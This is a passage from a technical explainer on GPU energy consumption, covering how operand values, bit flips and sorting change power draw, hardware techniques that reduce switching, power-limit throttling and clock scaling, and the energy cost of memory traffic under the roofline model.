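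**Bits.** They next filled one matrix with copies of a random number and the other with copies of a different one, then randomised some of the bits in every entry. Power rose as they randomised more bits, whether they started with the most significant bits or the least significant.

**Order.** Sorting the values in the matrices lowered power. Aligning the sorted matrices so that the lowest values in one met the lowest values in the other reduced it further, while sorting only within each row reduced it less. These are some of the best results for judging the bit-flip explanation, because neither the values nor the operations changed.

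Replacing random entries with zeros lowered power in unsorted matrices. In sorted floating-point matrices, however, power rose until 30–40% of the entries were zeros, then fell.

Adding zeros to a sorted matrix could raise power by making successive values change more often. Neighbouring values in a sorted matrix are nearly the same, so a stretch of it is roughly one number repeated many times. If a random share s of the entries become zeros, the value changes wherever a zero sits next to a non-zero entry, which happens at a fraction 2s(1 − s) of the steps. With no zeros, the value never changes. With 35% zeros it changes at 46% of the steps, and with 50% zeros it changes at a maximum of half of them. Beyond that, most zeros have other zeros as neighbours, and the changes become rarer.

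This effect alone would put the peak at 50%. But zeros also save some energy, since multiplying by zero leaves all the one-bit products at zero, and that saving grows steadily with s. Together, the two effects move the peak below 50%, toward the measured 30–40%. In an unsorted matrix, the values already change at nearly every step, so only the saving from zeros remains.

Gregersen and colleagues repeated four of the FP16 experiments on three other Nvidia GPUs. The trends on the H100 and V100 matched those on the A100, but the changes were smaller on the RTX 6000, a workstation card. They suggest this is because the RTX 6000 is the oldest of the four and has a lower power limit and a different type of memory, but the V100 came out a year earlier. Matrix size may also have contributed. The RTX 6000 slowed down on 2,048-wide matrices, so the team used 512-wide ones, which may have left part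 of the chip idle and made baseline power a bigger share of the total.

The readings also varied by up to 10 watts when the cloud provider assigned a different A100. Gregersen and colleagues therefore ran each comparison on the same machine, but anyone applying the results to another card would have to allow for that difference.

### Six kinds of matrix in one sweep

The 60-combination test from the previous section gives the effect of operand values as a factor of 1.88. Kimpson and colleagues used six kinds of matrix in that test, and ran them again in a separate experiment that used only FP16. From least to most energy, they were:

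| Kind of matrix | How the researchers filled it |
|---|---|
| Zeros | every entry is 0 |
| Few values | random choices from 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Half zeros | random numbers, with every other column set to 0 |
| Uniform random | any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely |
| Normal random | a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Bit checkerboard | two values whose bits are all opposite |

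The last three used about the same amount of energy. In the FP16 experiment, multiplying zeros used 1.16 pJ per operation, and the most energy-intensive matrices used 1.83 times as much, about 2.1 pJ. Both figures include baseline power. Subtracting a baseline of about 0.39 pJ from each would raise the ratio to roughly 2.2, close to the 2.1 estimated above for FP64.

Kimpson and colleagues argue that the factor of 1.83 is slightly too low because they could not fix the GPU's clock. It ran at up to 1,410 MHz on the least demanding matrices and slowed to 1,335 MHz on the most demanding. A higher clock comes with a higher voltage, so the zeros used more energy than they would have at a common clock, and the random values used less. In the 60-combination test, where all six kinds of matrix had the same median clock, the median factor across five formats and two data locations was 1.88. For FP16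 with operands from main memory, the only group that matches the separate experiment, the factor was 1.94. Both results are higher than 1.83, which is consistent with their argument.

The bit checkerboard used about the same energy as random data, even though it should switch the input wires about twice as much. Its two FP16 values are 0101010101010101 (about 85.3) and 1010101010101010 (about −0.052). If a multiplier receives them alternately, all 16 bits flip each time, while two random 16-bit patterns differ in only about eight bits.

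One reason may be that the multiplier's output often stays the same. For half of the entries in the product, the two operands always have opposite bit patterns, so the GPU computes 85.3 × −0.052, then −0.052 × 85.3, and so on. Every input bit flips at each step, but the result remains about −4.4.

Another possible reason is that the values don't alternate when they reach each multiplier. A tensor core works on a small block of each matrix at once, and Nvidia does not publish the order in which it feeds values to individual multipliers. If a multiplier handled every second or every fourth value along a row, it would receive the same pattern each time. The power limit may also have hidden a difference, since the GPU reached it in the most demanding tests. Kimpson and colleagues warn that flipping every input bit does not guarantee the most switching inside the tensor cores.

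### How well bit flips explain the results

These researchers measured the power of a whole GPU and inferred what was happening inside it. None of them observed a wire switching, and Bhalachandra et al. and Gregersen et al. both present bit flips as a hypothesis.

The experiments on order are the strongest evidence for this explanation. Sorting a matrix changes only which values are next to each other. The block and stripe patterns change power by a large amount even though the share of zeros stays at 50%. If a given number always took the same amount of energy to process, neither sorting nor these patterns would change power.

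Two other explanations fit the low power of zeros but not the rest of the evidence. If the GPU skipped multiplications by zero, it would finish sooner, but the running times in the 2024 experiments did not change. A chip can also switch off a multiplier briefly when an input is zero, which saves no time. But then the checkerboard of zeros and constants should have used little power, and it did not.

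The other explanation is data compression, since a matrix of identical values would compress well and take less energy to transfer. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) considered this in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, after their benchmarks gave different times for different values. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can compress data on its way to and from memory, but only if the program requests compression when reserving the memory. Ordinary programs don't, and Tao and colleagues found no sign that theirs had.

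Gregersen and colleagues tried to predict power directly from the bits, and this evidence fits least well. For each experiment, they calculated bit alignment, which is the share of bits that agree between the two values being multiplied, and Hamming weight, which is the number of bits that are 1. Power tended to be lower when alignment was higher or Hamming weight was lower, but they describe this as "not an entirely consistent trend".

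That is less damaging than it sounds, because neither alignment nor Hamming weight measures flips. Flips depend on the value that was on the same wire a moment earlier. Alignment compares a value in the first matrix with the value it multiplies in the second, and these two travel on different wires. Hamming weight ignores order, so sorting does not change it and it cannot explain why sorting lowers power. It probably affects power because an operand with few 1s prevents many of the changes in the one-bit products.

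A better test would count the bit flips on each wire and compare the total with the measured energy, but that requires knowing the route each value takes through the chip. Bhalachandra and colleagues explain why this is hard even for ordinary arithmetic units. Each multiply-add unit has 192 input bits, 64 for each of the two factors and 64 for the running total. The GPU also keeps switching between groups of threads that share the unit, so consecutive inputs may come from different parts of the matrix.

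How the values affect a multiplication also depends on the software. On a B300, a recent Blackwell GPU, Tao and colleagues found that setting every weight to the same value cut the time of a grouped multiplication (several multiplications in one kernel) by 34%, but hardly changed the time of an ordinary multiplication with the same number of operations. They did not record power or clock speed, so their result is only weak evidence about energy. Still, it suggests that a pattern that saves energy in one kernel may not save any in another.

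Bit flips therefore explain well why the values affect power and whether most changes to them raise or lower it. But they can't yet be used to calculate the energy of a particular matrix multiplication, which has to be measured with the same kernel on the same chip.

### Real weights and activations

*Low-Power Data Streaming in Systolic Arrays* (Peltekis, Filippas and colleagues, 2023) examined the BF16 weights of two trained image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and MobileNet. The weights lay between −1 and 1, and most were very close to zero. Their exponents clustered around a few values, so neighbouring exponents differed in few bits. Their fractions were spread almost evenly over all 128 possible values, like random bits.

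If the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, roughly five to six of the 16 bits flip on average between two unrelated values, compared with eight for completely random bits. The 7-bit fraction, if random, accounts for 3.5 of these flips, the sign for 0.5, and the exponent for about 1.6. Most of the flips are therefore in the fraction, which also goes through the large grid of one-bit products.

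Multiplying trained weights should therefore use nearly as much energy as multiplying random numbers. The A100 sweep supports this, since bell-curve values used about as much energy as the most demanding pattern Kimpson and colleagues could construct. Training also tends to leave related weights scattered through a matrix, and there is no reason to expect the sorted order that saved energy in the experiments.

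Activations vary more. Many image networks, including ResNet50, use ReLU, a function that turns every negative activation into zero, so a large share of the next layer's inputs are zeros. Most current language models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero. Their activations probably behave more like random numbers, except where a developer has padded short texts with dummy tokens. The backward pass also multiplies gradients, the values used to adjust the network's weights, but none of these experiments tested them.

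There are few direct measurements on trained models. The closest example is the Pythia-6.9B test from the previous section, but it mixed number formats, and Kimpson and colleagues did not run the same layer on random values for comparison.

A cleaner experiment would run one kernel on the trained values in their original order, on the same values shuffled, and on random numbers from a similar distribution. Comparing the first two runs would show whether the order of the values in a real model saves energy, and comparing the last two would show whether the values themselves save energy.

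Until someone does this, the best guess is that dense matrices in an ordinary language model fall near the top of the measured range and vary by much less than a factor of 1.88. The possible range is still wide, because a developer can choose to multiply zeros. A benchmark on values drawn from a bell curve probably comes close to the energy of normal work, while a benchmark on zeros would underestimate it by almost half.

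Bhalachandra and colleagues warn that engineers who design data centres using GPU tests on constant inputs will underestimate the peak power of a server or a whole rack. They also point out that many scientific programs start with arrays of zeros that gradually fill with irregular values. If thousands of GPUs run such a program together, their power will rise at the same time.

Developers might also be able to use the effect to save energy. Gregersen and colleagues propose shifting weights to have a larger average, or rearranging them so that similar values are adjacent. A developer can reorder the neurons within a layer without changing the output, as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. This moves entire rows or columns, so it cannot fully sort a matrix, and the saving would probably be smaller than in the sorting experiments. The researchers have not yet tested either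 idea on a real model.

### Hardware that reduces switching

Chip designers can change how strongly energy depends on the values. Much of the work on this concerns systolic arrays, the type of circuit that Google's TPUs use for matrix multiplication.

A systolic array is a grid of small processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. In the version that Peltekis and colleagues studied, the first matrix enters from the left and the second from the top. In every clock cycle, each element multiplies the two values it holds and adds the result to its running total. It then passes the value from the first matrix to the right and the value from the second matrix down. When the last values have gone through, each element holds one entry of the matrix product.

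The order of the values directly affects power in a systolic array, because they travel along each row in single file and every register in the row receives them in the same sequence. If the sequence alternates between 1.0 and 2.0, each change flips eight bits in every register along the row, one register after another. The layout of the matrix determines this sequence, whereas on a GPU it is hard to know which value follows which.

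Peltekis and colleagues combined two techniques for reducing these flips. One of them, zero-value clock gating, handles zeros in the inputs. A detector at the edge of the array checks each input and sends a one-bit signal along with it. When the signal marks a zero, the registers keep their old contents and the element skips the multiplication, because the product is zero. Loading the zero into the registers would flip bits, and loading the next non-zero value would flip bits again.

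This technique removes the extra energy used by isolated zeros, which probably caused the rise in power in sorted matrices on the A100. It saves less on long runs of zeros, because nothing changes after the first zero anyway. Peltekis and colleagues saw this effect in the conventional array, which also used less power when zeros were very common.

The other technique, bus-invert coding, reduces flips in the weights. Before sending a value, the encoder counts how many bits differ from the value already on the wires. If more than half differ, it inverts every bit and signals this on one extra wire so the receiver can undo it. Suppose the wires carry the fraction 0000011 and the next one is 1111000. Six of the seven bits differ, so the encoder sends 0000111 instead. This flips one bit plus the signal on the extra wire, for a total of two flips instead of six.

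The average saving is much smaller than in this example. For random 7-bit fractions, the encoder reduces the expected number of flips by 17%, from 3.5 to about 2.9, including those on the extra wire. It would barely reduce flips in the exponents, because neighbouring exponents rarely differ in more than half of their bits. Peltekis and colleagues therefore encoded only the fractions.

They designed a 16 × 16 array for BF16 and used engineering software to estimate its power when processing 100 photographs. Together, the two techniques reduced switching in the data streams by 29% on average. Dynamic power fell by 9.4% for ResNet50 and 6.2% for MobileNet, with savings of between 1% and 19% in individual layers. Power fell less than switching because the multipliers and adders use most of the energy. Bus-invert coding doesn't reduce their energy use, because each element has to restore the original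 fraction before it multiplies. The extra circuits made the array 5.7% larger, but they would add a smaller percentage to a bigger array because the encoders sit only along the edge.

These numbers are estimates for a circuit with 45-nanometre transistors, not measurements of a TPU. Unlike this circuit, Google's first TPU kept the weights in place and streamed the inputs past them, so bus-invert coding would have fewer weight flips to remove. Zero gating could still help in such a design, but language models with few exact zeros would benefit less than ResNet50.

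Gating also affects estimates of operations from energy, because it lowers the energy of multiplying by zero but leaves the energy for dense random data almost unchanged, which widens the gap between them. The factor of 1.88 from the A100 could be too small for a chip with effective zero gating.

Nvidia made all the GPUs in these experiments, but Bhalachandra and colleagues repeated their comparison of random and constant matrices on an AMD EPYC processor, a conventional server CPU. Using all 64 cores, the processor multiplied 3,344-wide FP64 matrices at about 2 trillion operations per second with either kind of data. It drew about 158 watts on constants and about 188 watts, or 19% more, on random values. Including baseline power, that is 79 pJ per operation for constants and 94 pJ for random values.

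The CPU's difference of 15 pJ per operation is larger than the A100's 9 pJ, but it is a smaller share of the total because a CPU spends much more energy on everything besides arithmetic. The CPU also ran well below its 280-watt power limit, so the limit could not have distorted the comparison. The power used by its main memory hardly changed, which suggests that the extra switching took place inside the processor.

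## Power limits and clock changes

Operations that use more energy raise a GPU's power draw until it reaches the power limit. The GPU then slows its clock to stay at that limit, so the work takes longer. The slower clock also lets the GPU run at a lower voltage, so each operation uses somewhat less energy than it would at full speed.

### How a GPU sets its clock

A GPU can run at many different clock frequencies. The H100, a Hopper data-centre GPU, can run at anything from 345 to 1,980 MHz. Built-in software called firmware chooses the frequency by repeating the same few steps many times a second:

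1. Sensors on the circuit board measure the power flowing into the card.
2. The firmware compares this with the power limit, which is 700 watts on an H100.
3. If the power is too high, the firmware lowers the clock and then the voltage.
4. If there is power to spare and the clock is below its maximum, the firmware raises the voltage and then the clock.

Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, or DVFS, and they call slowing the clock throttling.

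The voltage a chip needs depends on its clock speed because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Signals have to pass through a chain of logic gates within each clock cycle. A faster clock leaves less time for this, so it needs a higher voltage. But transistors need a minimum voltage to work reliably, and once the voltage is that low, slowing the clock further does not reduce it. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting voltage curve on modern GPUs as nearly flat at low clock speeds and steep near the maximum.

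Main memory has its own clock, which the power limit does not normally affect. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) lowered an H100's power limit in steps from 700 to 200 watts, and its memory clock stayed at 1,593 MHz throughout.

A chip's published peak speed assumes a clock that the chip may not be able to sustain. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers from its 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations per cycle. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz in this format, so the peak is 989 trillion operations per second. If the power limit holds the clock at 1,400 MHz, the maximum falls to 757 trillion, and utilisation cannot exceed 77% of the published peak even if the tensor cores are busy every cycle.

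A GPU can also briefly exceed its usual power limit. Liu and colleagues found that the B200, which has a 1,000-watt limit, draws roughly 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds after it goes from idle to full load. Kernels run 13–21% faster during this period, so a benchmark that lasts a fraction of a second can overestimate the GPU's sustained speed.

### A worked example

Suppose a chip has a power limit of 700 watts and a baseline of 100 watts, which leaves 600 watts for operations. One program's operands cost 1.0 pJ per operation and another's cost 1.2 pJ, and both programs could use more than 600 watts if the chip allowed it. If the voltage is fixed, the rate of operations is the available power divided by the energy per operation:

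- 600 W ÷ 1.0 pJ = 600 trillion operations per second
- 600 W ÷ 1.2 pJ = 500 trillion operations per second

A power meter reads 700 watts for both programs, but a job of 10^18 operations takes 1,667 seconds with the first and 2,000 seconds with the second. The first uses 1.17 million joules and the second 1.40 million. Measuring total energy therefore still shows which operands require more energy, but measuring power alone does not.

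When a kernel runs at the power limit, Liu and colleagues approximate its running time as its energy divided by the limit. A kernel that uses 20% more energy, including the energy from baseline power, therefore takes about 20% longer.

Lowering the voltage along with the clock makes the difference smaller. Suppose the firmware can lower the voltage by 5% for each 10% cut in the clock. As the second program slows down, each of its operations uses less energy, so it does not have to slow down as much to stay within the power limit.

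| | 1.0 pJ operands | 1.2 pJ operands, fixed voltage | 1.2 pJ operands, falling voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, compared with the first program | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Energy per operation without baseline (pJ) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Operations per second (trillions) | 600 | 500 | 547 |
| Energy per operation with baseline (pJ) | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Power (W) | 700 | 700 | 700 |

In the last column, the voltage is 4.4% lower, so its square is 8.6% lower. The second program uses 10% more energy per operation than the first, compared with 20% more at a fixed voltage.

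The correction may be smaller on real chips than in this example. Liu and colleagues report that voltage falls much less than the clock does when a GPU is at its power limit. Their model for predicting the energy of kernels on a B200 had an average error of 2.3% when it ignored voltage changes and 1.0% when it included the measured voltage curves. The gain is modest because kernels at the power limit all run within a narrow range of clock speeds.

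### Matrices that multiply faster

This behaviour can make a benchmark misleading. The engineer Horace He described a well-known case in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024). In 2022 he multiplied two 8,192-wide matrices with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, and measured 258 trillion operations per second. He then ran the same multiplication in the test program that comes with CUTLASS, another Nvidia library, and measured 288 trillion. The gain of nearly 12% was surprising because Nvidia had already optimised cuBLAS heavily.

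The CUTLASS test program filled its matrices with more predictable values than the other test did. Fewer circuits switched as a result, so the A100 could run at a higher clock within its 400-watt limit. If the GPU drew the full 400 watts in both tests, each operation used 1.39 pJ in the CUTLASS test and 1.55 pJ in the other, including baseline power.

In *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU*, Ujeniya filled matrices with random numbers, steadily increasing numbers or a constant. The choice of values changed the power draw on one GPU and the run time on two others.

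On the A40, all three FP32 multiplications drew the GPU's limit of 300 watts. Of the three, the multiplication with constant matrices ran at the highest clock and finished first, while the one with random matrices ran at the lowest clock and finished last. On the A100, all three FP64 multiplications ran at 1,410 MHz and took the same time, but they drew different amounts of power. The one with random matrices just reached the 400-watt limit without slowing the clock. On an H100 that the computing centre had limited to 500 watts, the clock fell and the speeds differed again.

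Gregersen and colleagues saw no change in time because their smaller matrices mostly kept the GPU from throttling, which is also why Ujeniya saw none on the A100.

In the A40 test, the faster runs also read more data from main memory, even though they did the same multiplication. Ujeniya suggests that a lower clock changes the timing of the threads so that they find more of their data in the cache. If so, changing the clock can affect both the voltage and the amount of data moved.

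### Changing the weights on a B300

Tao and colleagues accidentally found a larger difference in speed while comparing two ways of sending tokens between GPUs when training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The matrix multiplications also ran faster with one method, but only because the two tests used different weights. One test used normally distributed random numbers, and the other used whatever values were left in memory. When both used the same weights, the advantage disappeared.

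They then reproduced the effect on a single B300, changing only the values of the BF16 weights. Each test performed about 35 trillion operations, either as one large (dense) multiplication or as a group of eight smaller ones in the same kernel. The speeds in this table are calculated from the multiplication times.

| Weights | Grouped: time (ms) | Grouped: trillion operations per second | Dense: time (ms) | Dense: trillion operations per second |
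|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal random | 31.1 | 1,133 | 24.7 | 1,423 |
| Random signs, fixed magnitude | 26.0 | 1,354 | 24.2 | 1,456 |
| One constant | 20.6 | 1,707 | 24.4 | 1,445 |
| Zeros | 18.9 | 1,862 | 19.4 | 1,811 |

Compared with normal random weights, zeros cut the time by 39% for the grouped multiplication and by 21% for the dense one. If the GPU was at its power limit with the random weights, the zeros must have cut energy by at least the same percentages, because power could not have gone up.

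Tao and colleagues do not claim that the B300 was at its power limit. They ran the test once, with the cases in a fixed order, and kept only the median of five timings for each case. They did not record power or clock speed, so they could not test whether throttling was the cause. Each case lasted only about a fifth of a second, including the warm-up. If the B300 allows a brief burst of extra power, as the B200 does, the whole case may have run during that burst.

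In a separate stress test, Tao and colleagues ran grouped matrix multiplications with random values on four B300s for several seconds at a time, increasing the number of rows in each multiplication from about 4,000 to 32,000. The power limiter was active in 99.3% of the readings, so the chips were almost always at their power limit. As the matrices grew, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and the speed fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second. The number of operations per clock cycle hardly changed, so the slower clock accounts for nearly all of the lost speed.

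With the board near its limit of 1,100 watts, these speeds correspond to about 0.81 pJ per operation for the smallest matrices and 0.95 pJ for the largest, including baseline power. Energy per operation rose 17%, although a slower clock should have allowed a lower voltage. The larger grouped multiplications must therefore have used more energy in some other way, but Tao and colleagues could not determine how. A dense multiplication with the same number of operations stayed at about 1,410 trillion operations per second throughout.

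The stress test offers some indirect support for throttling in the first experiment. With random weights, the first experiment's grouped and dense kernels ran at 1,133 and 1,423 trillion operations per second, close to their speeds in the largest stress tests. With zeros, the gap between the two kernels almost vanished. Both results make sense if the grouped kernel uses more energy per operation and so loses more speed at the power limit. But the two experiments used different matrix shapes, so the similar speeds could be a coincidence. Confirming throttling would require repeating the first experiment for longer while recording power and clock speed.

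### Saving energy makes a kernel faster

When a GPU is at its power limit, reducing the number of clock cycles a kernel takes, as programmers usually try to do, can make the kernel slower if it also increases the energy used. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication kernel for the B200 that moves less data than the best cuBLAS kernel. For 8,192-wide matrices in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of values share a scale, their kernel took 0.6% more cycles but used 5.6% less energy. The GPU could therefore run at a higher clock, and the multiplication finished about 5% sooner. Another version of their kernel took 2% fewer cycles than the first but used 4% more energy, and it ran slower than the first.

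The faster kernel used 381 millijoules for 1.1 trillion operations, or 0.35 pJ per operation including baseline power. At 1,000 watts, this is about 2,900 trillion operations per second. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran reported 3,851 trillion for FP8 on the same GPU, but it probably can't sustain that speed on random values, so the ceiling of 0.26 pJ per operation calculated from that speed is too low for ordinary data.

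Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on the H100 in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*. They modified an attention kernel so that one transfer delivered the same data to two neighbouring processing units, which had previously each fetched their own copy. The kernel ran 1.5–3% faster because the power saved let the GPU raise its clock. The tensor cores were already busy most of the time, up to 96% in the largest tests, and the change did not make them busier.

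They also tested Wormhole, an AI accelerator made by Tenstorrent, which has a limit of 85 watts per chip. Wormhole can multiply BF16 numbers in a single pass through its multipliers at reduced precision, or in several passes at full precision. With all 64 cores active, the chip ran at 86% of its normal clock in single-pass mode and completed about 60 trillion operations per second. At full precision, it slowed to 57% and completed about 31 trillion. If the chip drew the full 85 watts in both cases, it used about 1.4 pJ per operation in single-pass mode and 2.7 pJ at full precision.

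### Energy per operation at different clocks

Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage can change the energy per operation on the A100 by a factor of roughly 1.5, but they did not measure it. The best evidence on newer GPUs comes from experiments that lower the power limit or clock speed.

Ujeniya and colleagues multiplied 32,768-wide FP64 matrices of random numbers on 16 H100s and 16 H200s, running the test 50 times on each GPU at each power limit from 200 to 700 watts. Both types were generally more efficient at lower limits. Above 500 watts, each extra 100 watts increased speed by about 10%. Going from 500 to 700 watts therefore raised power by 40% and speed by about 21%, so each operation used about 16% more energy, including baseline power.

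The effect of voltage alone must be larger than this, because a faster chip spreads its baseline power over more operations. The H100's memory drew 100–110 watts in these tests, and the memory clock never changed. If 100–150 watts of the total did not depend on processor speed, the rest of the energy per operation rose by 24–30% between the 500-watt and 700-watt limits. That would require a voltage increase of 11–14% for a 21% faster clock. This rough estimate uses rounded figures and covers only the upper part of the H100's range. A factor of 1.5 over the whole range is plausible, but these results do not confirm it.

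The factor also probably differs between generations. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fixed the clock of four Nvidia GPUs at different frequencies and measured their power, mostly on simulations of molecules. At low clocks, power rose in a straight line. Above a certain frequency, which depended on the GPU and the program, it curved upwards:

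- below f_t: power = W₀ + af
- above f_t: power = W₀ + af + b(f − f_t)²

Here f is the clock frequency, f_t is the frequency at which the curve begins, W₀ is the baseline power, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. The curve was steeper on the older A40 and A100 than on the H100 and H200, so a voltage factor measured on an A100 would probably be too high for an H100.

The formula also shows why the slowest clock is not the most efficient. For a compute-bound program, the speed is proportional to f, so the energy per operation is proportional to power divided by f:

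W₀/f + a + b(f − f_t)²/f

The first term is the baseline energy, which shrinks as the clock gets faster. The last term applies only above f_t and grows with the clock. Total energy is lowest at f = √(f_t² + W₀/b), which is always above f_t. Afzal and colleagues use a simpler approximation, √(W₀/b), which leaves out f_t. The most efficient clock is faster when the baseline is higher and slower when the curve is steeper. For one simulation on the A100, it was 990 MHz, or 70% of the maximum.

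Afzal and colleagues saved more energy by setting the clock directly than by lowering the power limit. On an H200, FIRESTARTER, a program that puts as much load on a chip as possible, used about 10 pJ per operation at the most efficient clock speed and 12.5 pJ at the most efficient power limit. The lowest power limit they tried on the H200 was 400 watts, which may not have slowed the clock to its most efficient speed.

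A power limit that is too low can waste a lot of energy. In the tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, the H200 became much less efficient at a 200-watt limit, because its memory used so much of the power that the processor had to slow down drastically. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found a sharper drop in efficiency when Blackwell GPUs ran a language model for a single user. The model produced about 48 tokens per second at every limit from 400 to 600 watts. At 300 watts, its speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and the energy per token for the whole system rose by a factor of 2.5, so the system must still have been drawing about 80% of its previous power. But when the same GPUs handled four requests per second, energy per token was 4% lower at the 300-watt limit than at the 400-watt limit.

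## Memory traffic and memory-bound work

A GPU uses more energy per operation when it has to wait for data from main memory, even when waiting lowers its power. The effect is small for large matrix multiplications, where the GPU does hundreds of operations for each byte it fetches, but very large for a chatbot writing a single reply, where the GPU does about one operation per byte.

### Operations per byte

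A kernel's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved between main memory and the chip. It depends on the size and shape of the kernel's matrices. Multiplying two square FP16 matrices with n rows each takes 2n³ operations. If the GPU reads both inputs once and writes the result once, it moves 3n² values of 2 bytes each, or 6n² bytes. The intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3, so matrices with 2,048 rows give about 683 operations per byte.

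To multiply a matrix by a single column of numbers, the GPU has to read all n² entries of the matrix, but it uses each one for only one multiply-add. At 2 bytes per entry, that is 2n² operations for roughly 2n² bytes, or about 1 operation per byte, however large the matrix is. Storing the matrix in an 8-bit format halves the bytes and raises the intensity to about 2 operations per byte.

The actual traffic also depends on the cache. A kernel works through its matrices in blocks and reads many values several times. The repeated reads don't reach main memory if the cache still holds the data. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) predicted the memory traffic of 99 language-model runs on an A100 and compared it with the GPU's counters. Their predictions were off by 263% on average when they left out the cache. The error fell to 5.3% when they modelled the cache at its real size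 and let data stay in it from one kernel to the next.

### The roofline model

The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues introduced, gives the highest speed a kernel can reach at a given intensity. Patrou, Prokopenko and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels*, write it as:

speed = min(mα, f)

Here α is the arithmetic intensity, m is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and f is the chip's peak speed in operations per second. On a graph of speed against α, the speed rises in a straight line until it reaches f and then stays flat. A kernel on the slope is memory-bound, because the supply of data limits its speed, while one on the flat part is compute-bound, because the arithmetic units limit its speed.

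*TileMaxSim* (Sharma, 2026) calculates the intensity at which the memory and compute limits meet on an H100. The chip's peak for 16-bit numbers is 989.5 trillion operations per second and its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the limits meet at 989.5 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte. A kernel with an intensity of 30 can reach at most about 100 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the peak, and one with an intensity of 1 can reach at most 3.35 trillion.

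Nvidia also advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion, but this applies only to matrices with zeros in a special pattern. Using it for ordinary matrices would wrongly put the crossover at 591. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but faster memory, which lowers its crossover to 206. The crossover for an A100 with 80 GB of memory is about 153.

The same routine can be memory-bound or compute-bound depending on its inputs. Sharma studied a search routine that compares every token of a query with every token of a document. With 32-token queries, the routine's arithmetic intensity is at most 32, far below the H100's crossover. It rises to about 512 when the query and document each have about 1,000 tokens.

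A kernel can also run far below both limits. Sharma compressed the documents so that the routine moved 15.9 times fewer bytes, but it took three times as long. It used less than 2% of the memory bandwidth because the GPU spent its time looking up billions of values at scattered addresses. Sharma did not measure energy, but a kernel that takes three times as long uses three times as much baseline energy, so moving fewer bytes does not guarantee lower energy use.

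### The energy used to fetch a byte

Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Each bit is stored as a charge on a tiny capacitor. To read data, the memory connects a whole row of capacitors to amplifiers, which detect the charges and hold their values. It then sends the requested part of the row across the memory chip, down through vertical wires in the stack, and over to the GPU, where it crosses the processor to reach the arithmetic units. The wires along this path are much longer than those inside a multiplier.

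Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of memory access on the A100 at 13.1 pJ per bit, or 105 pJ per byte, based on published tests. The memory uses 4.6 pJ of this, and moving the bit across the GPU uses the other 8.5 pJ. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 11.68 pJ per bit for the H100. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a newer generation of memory. This figure is much lower probably because it leaves out the path across the GPU.

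In figures from Karfakis and colleagues, an FP16 operation on the A100's tensor cores uses 0.70 pJ. At that rate, fetching one 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as 300 of these operations.

The energy also depends on the data, as it does in the arithmetic units. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 36 HBM2 chips and found that they used 29.4% more power when every wire in one of their internal connections kept flipping than when the wires stayed constant. In a demanding memory test on three H200s, a GPU's memory alone drew up to 248 watts on average, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt limit.

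### Energy at three intensities

Adding memory traffic to the simple power model gives:

energy per operation = arithmetic energy + (energy per byte ÷ intensity) + (baseline power × time per operation)

The table applies this to FP16 on an A100, with 0.70 pJ for arithmetic and 105 pJ per byte. It assumes the highest speed the roofline model allows and a baseline of 80 watts, which is within the range of idle power measured on A100s.

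| | 1 operation per byte | 30 operations per byte | 300 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by | memory | memory | arithmetic |
| Operations per second (trillions) | 2.04 | 61.2 | 312 |
| Arithmetic (pJ per operation) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Memory traffic (pJ per operation) | 104.9 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Baseline (pJ per operation) | 39.2 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Total (pJ per operation) | 144.8 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
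| Power (W) | 295 | 337 | 407 |

At 1 operation per byte, the GPU uses about 110 times as much energy per operation as it does at 300 operations per byte, because its speed falls by a factor of 153 while its power falls by only 28%.

The last column is too optimistic. Its 407 watts slightly exceeds the A100's 400-watt limit, and the formula ignores the energy needed to move operands between the caches and the arithmetic units. Kimpson and colleagues measured about 2.1 pJ per operation for random FP16 values. An operation in the first column still uses about 70 times that much energy.

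The H100 figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* show a similar pattern. With arithmetic at 0.52 pJ per operation and memory traffic at 93 pJ per byte, the energy per operation, excluding baseline power, falls from 94 pJ at an intensity of 1 operation per byte to 0.83 pJ at 300.

A GPU can fetch the next block of data while it multiplies the current one, so only the slower task affects the running time, but both use energy. In the last column, fetching data adds no time, yet it uses half as much energy as the arithmetic. This is one reason running time is a poor guide to energy. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose times were within 10% of each other but whose energy per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

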